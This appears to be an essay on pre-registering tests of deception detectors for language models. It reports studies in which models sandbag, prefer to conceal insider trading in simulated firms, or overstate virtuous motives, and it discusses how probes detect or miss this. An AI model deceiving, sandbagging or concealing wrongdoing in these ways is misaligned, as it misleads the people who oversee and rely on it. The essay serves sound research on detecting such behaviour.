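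This calculation applies to repeated tests of the same claim. If the researcher changes the detector each time, a failure is weaker evidence against the next version, and they could keep testing new versions indefinitely. In the example, the researcher therefore allows three declared detectors for this head, including the one that failed. They will stop sooner if a test shows that the true AUROC is below 0.60, which they consider too weak to be useful, or if they can't get enough cases for 80% power. Sion ended a project for a similar reason. A further test with about 600 families would have had only about 35% power if the true accuracy was close to 52%, as the exploratory results suggested.

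After stopping, the researcher publishes all the failures and runs no more declared tests on this head unless outside evidence appears, such as another team's results. A claim about another head would need its own registration.

### The finished registration

The researcher attaches the files and the log of earlier attempts to this registration, and posts it before the colleague writes any cases.

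| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| History | Second of at most three declared detectors for this head. The first scored 0.58 against a pass bar of 0.70. The head came from a search of 1,024, and the attached log lists every later variant. |
| Hypothesis | When the model has a reason to deceive, head 17 in layer 20 gives higher scores to deceptive answers than to honest ones. The expected AUROC is 0.70. |
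| Model and prompts | The exact model file, identified by its hash, with the attached system prompt and sampling settings. The colleague writes 60 families of 20 prompts from the attached instructions and publishes their hash before running the model. |
| Detector | Project the head's output for each answer token onto the attached direction and take the maximum. High scores mean deception. |
| Training data | The attached texts, with the same share of finance texts in both classes. No further training. |
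| Labels | Two people label each answer without seeing its score. The colleague keeps the labels until the researcher has handed over all the scores. |
| Exclusions | Prompts with fewer than four correct answers out of five in the knowledge check, and answers that the labellers find unclear or disagree about. No others. |
| Sample | Five deceptive and five honest answers from each of the first 40 eligible families. With fewer than 37 families, the test is inconclusive and the labels stay sealed. |
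| Primary measure | AUROC over all 400 answers, with one-sided 95% limits from 10,000 random draws of whole families. |
| Pass bar | The lower limit must be above 0.60. |
| Evidence against | An upper limit below 0.70 rejects the expected strength. If the lower limit is also above 0.60, the researcher reports a real but weaker signal. If neither limit meets its condition, the result is inconclusive and counts as a failed attempt. |
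| Positive control | Before the labels arrive, the same code must detect explicitly instructed lies in a separate set with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Otherwise the researcher stops and reports a technical failure. |
| Other controls | A pass counts only if the head also outscores at least 96 of 100 directions trained on shuffled labels. The researcher may claim that the activations add to the text only if the lower limit of the head's lead over the better of 0.5 and the attached text classifier is above zero. |
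| After a pass | Another person repeats the test on 40 new families. Until it passes again, the researcher calls the result unreplicated. |
| After a failure | At most one more declared detector, on new families. The researcher abandons the head now if the upper limit is below 0.60 or if the next test would have less than 80% power. |
| Publication | The scores, labels, code and any departures from the plan, within three months, whatever the result. |

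## What declared experiments have shown in practice

A real study from 2026 closely resembles the invented example. Apollo Research had used deception probes successfully on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a researcher tested whether they would also work on five smaller Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes failed badly on one kind of deception. The researcher explored possible reasons, fixed a prediction, and then tested it on a model left out of that exploration.

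### Probes that ranked sandbagging backwards

The researcher used three sets of labelled responses that Apollo had released, covering role-played deception, insider trading and sandbagging. The 70-billion-parameter model had written all of them. Each small model only read the responses, and the researcher averaged its activations at one layer over each response.

On held-out cases from the dataset used for training, the probes had an average AUROC of about 0.9. In the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging ranked the cases backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance can't explain this. Flipping the sign of the probes' scores would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but nobody would know to flip it without labelled sandbagging cases.

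This first study set only one pass threshold, for a positive control. A probe trained and tested on role-playing had to score 0.94 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and it scored 0.9365. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the shortfall is about a quarter of a standard error. The researcher continued, noting that the score rose steadily with model size, which would be unlikely if the code had been reading the wrong activations. This was reasonable, but the researcher decided it after seeing the result. Stating a tolerance with the threshold would have settled in advance whether a shortfall this small counted as a failure.

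### A frozen test of token pooling

The role-playing responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers in a rigid format with tags. The researcher suspected that averaging over the whole response made the probe sensitive to this difference, and explored this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Removing the tags hardly helped. Replacing each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer raised the AUROC on Llama but barely changed it on Gemma. On Llama, the effect also depended on which tokens the researcher pooled.

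The researcher took this last observation as the hypothesis. They used the Llama results to choose pooling over the final four tokens as the alternative to pooling over the whole response, then froze the protocol and ran it on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The primary measure was the change in AUROC from the original responses to the fixed sentence under whole-response pooling, minus the same change under final-four-token pooling.

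| Pooling | Original responses | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher calculated the interval by resampling the 912 cases 10,000 times, using the same resampled cases in all four conditions. The choice of tokens therefore strongly affected how the probe responded to the fixed sentence, as predicted. The result doesn't provide a working detector, since both AUROCs for the fixed sentence are below 0.5.

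The researcher later discovered that the code had treated the second half of some training responses as a new message instead of a continuation. Correcting this gave a difference of 0.395, which the researcher reported beside the declared result without replacing it. The frozen protocol had included a check that the code could reproduce the old AUROC of 0.221 to within 0.020, but the check passed because the old run contained the same mistake. In a second later analysis, the researcher split the cases by source and found the same pattern in each part.

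### Why the confirmation is partial

The 3-billion-parameter Llama had not been used to choose the four-token window, but it was one of the five models in the original study. The researcher therefore already knew one of the four AUROCs in the declared measure, and the other three were new.

The new model processed the same sandbagging responses as the earlier ones, so any peculiarity of those texts could have produced the same pattern in every model. Testing another model shows that the effect isn't unique to the model that suggested it, but not that it would occur with other texts. The new model also came from the Llama family, and the only Gemma model in the exploration had shown almost no effect of the fixed sentence under whole-response pooling.

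The labels also largely matched the source of the questions. The sandbagging questions came from two collections, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. Only 21 of the deceptive cases came from MMLU, and only 29 of the honest ones came from WMDP. A predictor that used only each question's source would have an AUROC of 0.946. The probes may have detected the topic instead of the deception, and 21 and 29 cases are too few to rule this out by analyzing each source separately.

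The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that each response's label was based on. A response labelled deceptive became a bare statement of an answer, so the AUROC measured how well the probe recovered the old label, which may not describe the new text. The researcher also trained a separate probe for each pooling rule, so the comparison changed both the probe and the tokens. The interval treats both probes as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them on only 287 examples.

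An interval so far from zero leaves little doubt that the effect is real for these texts and this model. More cases of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not resolve the other doubts. A stronger test would use a model from another family and new sandbagging responses written by the tested models, with equal shares of honest and deceptive answers from each source.

### Twenty-nine predictions and their bars

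Agarwal and colleagues registered many more predictions in a study of mathematical errors. Language models sometimes write a minus where a calculation needs a plus, or the reverse, and do the remaining steps correctly. The researchers used 1,000 cases to find which layers write the sign and to find a direction in the activations that separates minus from plus. They kept another 2,253 cases for testing.

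The researchers registered six predictions for each of five models about where the model determines the sign and what happens when they remove the minus direction. All but one had a numeric threshold. For example, they predicted that Llama would settle on the wrong sign in the last quarter of its layers in at least 60% of the held-out errors, and it did so in 79.2%.

| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Missed |
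|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the one prediction that failed, Agarwal and colleagues expected the direction to separate the two signs in a particular order at layers 75 and 78 of Qwen. The order was reversed at both layers, but the predicted order appeared at layer 79, where it held for 77.9% of case pairs. Without a frozen plan, a researcher could have chosen layer 79 after seeing the results and reported a success.

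Gemma's results were poor partly because the researchers had frozen layers 55 and 58, but the effects in the held-out data were stronger at layers 58 and 60. They still scored the frozen layers. However, the main text reports the stronger effects at layers 58 and 60 and describes those layers as frozen on the earlier data, which conflicts with the registration record in the appendix.

The total of 23 confirmed predictions out of 29 also includes one of Llama's six that came from an experiment added after registration and labelled exploratory. Without it, the count is 22 of 28. The label "near miss" is sometimes generous too. One of Gemma's near misses was a reversed order at the tested layers, much like the result that counted as a miss for Qwen.

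The thresholds for confirming a prediction also differed between models. Agarwal and colleagues registered the models one at a time between 31 August and 15 September, and used what they learned from earlier models to set later thresholds. This doesn't bias any single test, because nobody had seen that model's held-out results when its threshold was set. But it means that 23 of 29 isn't the success rate of one fixed hypothesis. For Gemma, they predicted that removing the direction would work, changing the sign in at least 5% of errors. For Phi-4, they predicted that it would fail, changing the sign in no more than 10%. A rate of 7% would have confirmed both predictions, although they make opposite claims. The actual rates were 27.3% for Gemma and 4.1% for Phi-4, so the models did differ.

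### New respondents in an almost identical test

The pooling study used a new model but old texts. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had a similar problem with simulated people. They gave Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is overbilling an insurer and either reports it or stays silent. The model answered as a survey respondent and rated the doctor's motives, while a probe measured how strongly the model's activations represented each motive. Wu and Shi wanted to know whether the ratings matched the probe's measurements.

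Their first registration concerned one motive, the intent to harm the colleague. They predicted that the model represented more malice than it expressed, and that this gap would be larger than in the version of the model without instruction training. The data didn't support the first prediction. They couldn't test the second, because that version used such a narrow range of ratings that the comparison was uninformative.

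Wu and Shi also departed from this plan. They changed how they calibrated the scale, added texts to the probe's training data and, after a first analysis, changed how they calculated the uncertainty. Each change may have been an improvement, but together the changes turned the registered study into a development stage. Wu and Shi disclosed them, then wrote a second registration for four motives, with frozen code, fixed exclusions, a decision rule and 200 new simulated respondents in each condition.

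The model's ratings of duty exceeded the internal readings by 0.49 and 0.61 in the two registered conditions, on a scale where 0 stands for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 for texts that state the motive. For concern for others, the gaps were 0.74 and 0.67. For self-interest and intent to harm, the differences were between −0.15 and −0.03, and all four intervals included zero. Wu and Shi conclude that the model overstates virtuous motives when it answers but doesn't hide malicious ones.

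The confirmatory results were within 0.02 of the pilot results in every condition, but the new respondents differed from the old ones only in details such as age, gender and whether they were students. Wu and Shi note that these details hardly affect the answers, and that even 20 respondents gave values within 0.03 of those from 200. The story, the survey questions, the probe's training texts and the model were all unchanged. The second test was therefore not severe by Mayo's standard, because it would almost certainly have agreed with the pilot even if the pilot's result was peculiar to this story.

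Wu and Shi calculated their intervals by resampling the 70 events behind the probe's training texts. This gave much wider intervals than treating the respondents as the only source of uncertainty, which would have understated the uncertainty with intervals of only about ±0.01 to ±0.02. However, their rule counted any interval that included zero as support for "no difference", so a sufficiently imprecise measurement would have passed. Setting a margin for how small the difference had to be would have made the test stronger.

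### When a check or a target fails

A declared comparison can lose its meaning even if the researcher follows the plan exactly. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested what makes a model prefer to conceal insider trading in a simulated company. The study measured two models' preference for a false "No" over a truthful "Yes" before they answered. The models were Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov registered the hypotheses in groups and used Holm's method within each.

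One experiment varied whether the manager already knew about the inside information. When she didn't, the preference for concealment was on average 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The increase depended strongly on how the question was worded. For positively worded questions it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but for negatively worded ones it was only 8 and 1.

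Another experiment varied whether concealment would preserve the company's gains or lose them. To check that the models had understood the rule, Shkolnikov asked them directly whether naming the source would cost the company its gains. The models did not answer reliably enough in the two conditions that mattered. An instruction to maximise profits increased concealment even when concealment would lose money. This could mean that the models weren't really pursuing profit, or that they misunderstood which answer would lose money. Shkolnikov still reports the numbers, but as exploratory results.

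The check works like a positive control. When it fails, the data are still intact but can no longer be interpreted as planned. Because he had already set the standard for the check, he couldn't decide afterwards that it mattered only if the results were inconvenient.

A target can also turn out to be worthless. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), language models are given questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will rise, and the right response is to decline. Before training a small model to do this, Aggarwal set a target of +42 on a score equal to the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones. He later calculated that a model that declined every question would score +50, beating the target without any judgement. The evaluation had 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, so such a model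 would be right 75% of the time and wrong 25%.

He replaced the score with the share of unanswerable questions declined minus the share of answerable questions declined. A model that declines everything scores zero on this measure. But he found that declining every question containing the word "will" would score perfectly, because all the unanswerable questions in those test sets contained it and none of the answerable ones did. He therefore wrote 240 more questions to separate the word from unanswerability, including answerable questions about the future and unanswerable ones about the present. The trained model still declined the right ones.

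Aggarwal's public registration covers an earlier part of the project, which diagnosed the problem in existing models. He recorded the +42 target only in his analysis notes, so he calls it declared in advance but not pre-registered.

In the same paper, a subgroup complicated a planned result. Aggarwal tested whether twelve models would make predictions as often with invented market indicators as with real ones. In the planned analysis of all twelve, the rates differed by 0.7 percentage points, with a 90% interval of −2.1 to 3.1, inside his margin of 5 points either way. But five of the models behaved the same whatever he showed them, which pulled the average difference towards zero. Among three Claude models that responded strongly, the prediction rate was 11.1 points higher with the invented indicators than with the real ones.

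Aggarwal had picked those three models because of how they responded, so the 11.1-point difference was a reason to run a new test. A later experiment used a display that was entirely invented, including the prices. The same three models had identical rates for real and invented displays, at 40.3%. The interval for the difference ran from −11.1 to 11.1 points, which includes both zero and the earlier estimate, so Aggarwal leaves the question open.

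### Longer records in medicine and psychology

These AI studies are too few and too different from one another to show whether registration generally reduces false claims. Medicine and psychology have much longer records. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials in advance, but had declared the main outcomes of the later ones on ClinicalTrials.gov.

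The fall is so large that chance is a poor explanation, but registration wasn't the only thing that changed. Standard treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add much benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither the use of placebos nor industry sponsorship accounted for the fall, but they couldn't rule out every other change around 2000.

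Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the declared one, which supports registration as a cause. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have claimed success, almost the same share as before 2000. Switching outcomes could therefore have produced the difference by itself, though this doesn't prove that earlier researchers did so.

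In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology articles. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registration either. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often attempt because they doubt the original finding. But even among the others, only about half had positive results. Researchers may also choose this format for risky ideas, since the journal will publish the paper even if the results are negative. That guarantee is separate from registration, and it also removes the incentive to leave negative results unpublished.

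A 2024 study by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, most of which had no guarantee of publication regardless of their results, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Preregistration alone may therefore do little about selective publication. For a team testing deception detectors, a promise to publish any result may be as important as the pass bar.

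Even the best of these comparisons can't show how much of the difference registration caused, because the researchers or the period also differed. Randomly assigning research teams to register or not would give a clearer answer, but it would be hard to stop the unregistered teams from planning more carefully once they knew they were being studied.

### Departures from registered plans

Registration also does less than it could because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published medical trials and found that only 147 were adequately registered. In 46 of those, the published main outcomes differed from the registered ones. Mathieu's team could judge the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. If researchers had made the changes for practical reasons unrelated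 to the results, we would expect a more even split.

Ben Goldacre and colleagues later checked 67 trials as five leading medical journals published them. In 58 trials, they found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal. On average, researchers added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, so readers often had no warning.

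In psychology, Aline Claesen and colleagues examined 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science* from 2015 to 2017. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every departure, and nine departed from their plans without disclosing it. Many departures were minor, and some plans were so vague that it was hard to tell whether the study had followed them.

Departing from a declared plan is not necessarily a fault, since a researcher may have to change it if, for example, a provider withdraws a model halfway through the experiment. Readers need to know what changed, when, and whether the researcher had already seen any relevant results. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew one of Gemma's bars on the day they registered it, before any measurement, which was harmless because the results couldn't have influenced the decision. Wu and Shi changed their measure of uncertainty after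 a first analysis, which is more serious, and they responded correctly by registering another test. The pooling researcher reported both the original 0.400 and the corrected 0.395, so readers could see that the correction made little difference.

Departures from the declared plan should be easier to detect in AI experiments than in medical trials. If the researcher freezes the code and data, another person can run the code on the data and compare the output with the paper. In a medical trial, someone has to read two long documents and decide whether "pain at six weeks" means the same thing in both.

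### Objections and replies

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that registration distracts from the deeper problem of weak theory. A vague theory can produce a prediction for almost any experiment, so a successful prediction is weak evidence for it. If a theory is precise, other people can work out what it predicts without a registration. On this view, researchers should spend their effort on better theories.

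The pooling study supports part of this objection. The researcher made a clear prediction and it came true, but the result doesn't explain why the probes ranked sandbagging backwards. The cause could be the answer's position in the response, the missing reasoning, the source of the questions or something else. Registration also can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to control for, such as the finance one.

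Detector research has few theories precise enough to predict which head or layer should carry a signal. As long as researchers find signals by searching, they need some protection against signals that appear by chance. Trying to write down what result would count against a claim can also show researchers that their theory is vague before they collect any data.

Berna Devezer and colleagues make a more technical objection. They argue that registration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid inference. It isn't necessary because an unregistered test can be valid, as noted in the earlier discussion of fixed detectors. Aggarwal's target of +42 illustrates why it isn't sufficient. He fixed the target before training, but a model that declined everything would have met it. Registration also doesn't make dependent cases independent or correct wrong labels.

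This is a good argument against treating registration as a mark of quality, but a weaker one against registering, because a reader who has the plan can judge whether the test was any good. Nobody could have noticed that the criteria Agarwal and colleagues set for Gemma and Phi-4 overlapped if there were no record of them.

Exploratory work needs no registration, although some researchers worry that registration would slow it down. Registering a confirmatory test can add only a short delay. Agarwal and colleagues froze their plan for Mistral on 14 September and ran the held-out test on 19 September. Collecting and labelling fresh cases usually takes much longer, and any valid test after a failure would need them, registered or not. A more realistic concern is that reviewers may dismiss honest exploration because it was not registered. Reviewers can avoid this by judging exploratory work by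 the hypotheses it suggests, without expecting it to confirm them.

A dishonest researcher can also game registration by running the test first and registering it afterwards. The protections described in the previous section make this harder but don't prevent it. A less obvious problem is that an honest researcher can register a test that is too easy to pass, either by setting a low bar or by collecting new cases that are almost certain to agree with the old ones, as the simulated respondents did. Such a test falls short of Mayo's standard even if the registration is public and the researcher follows it.

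The last objection, already raised in Horton and colleagues' argument, is that cheap replication is a better safeguard than registration. This is right when someone repeats the experiment on new material. Aggarwal repeated his comparison of real and invented indicators on 48 events that shared no asset or date with the original 24. In the seven models that responded to the displays, invented indicators produced 2.6 points more predictions than real ones, with a 90% interval of −0.7 to 5.9. This agrees with the earlier finding that any overall difference is small, although the interval extends slightly beyond his 5-point margin.

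The easiest replications are much less informative. Rerunning the pooling test with corrected code gave almost the same number, but it used the same 912 responses and so had the same imbalance between sources. Simulating a thousand more respondents would also be easy and would add almost nothing. A useful replication has to change whatever might have produced the result by accident. It also needs its own plan, because Vaccaro's point about easy searches applies to replications too.
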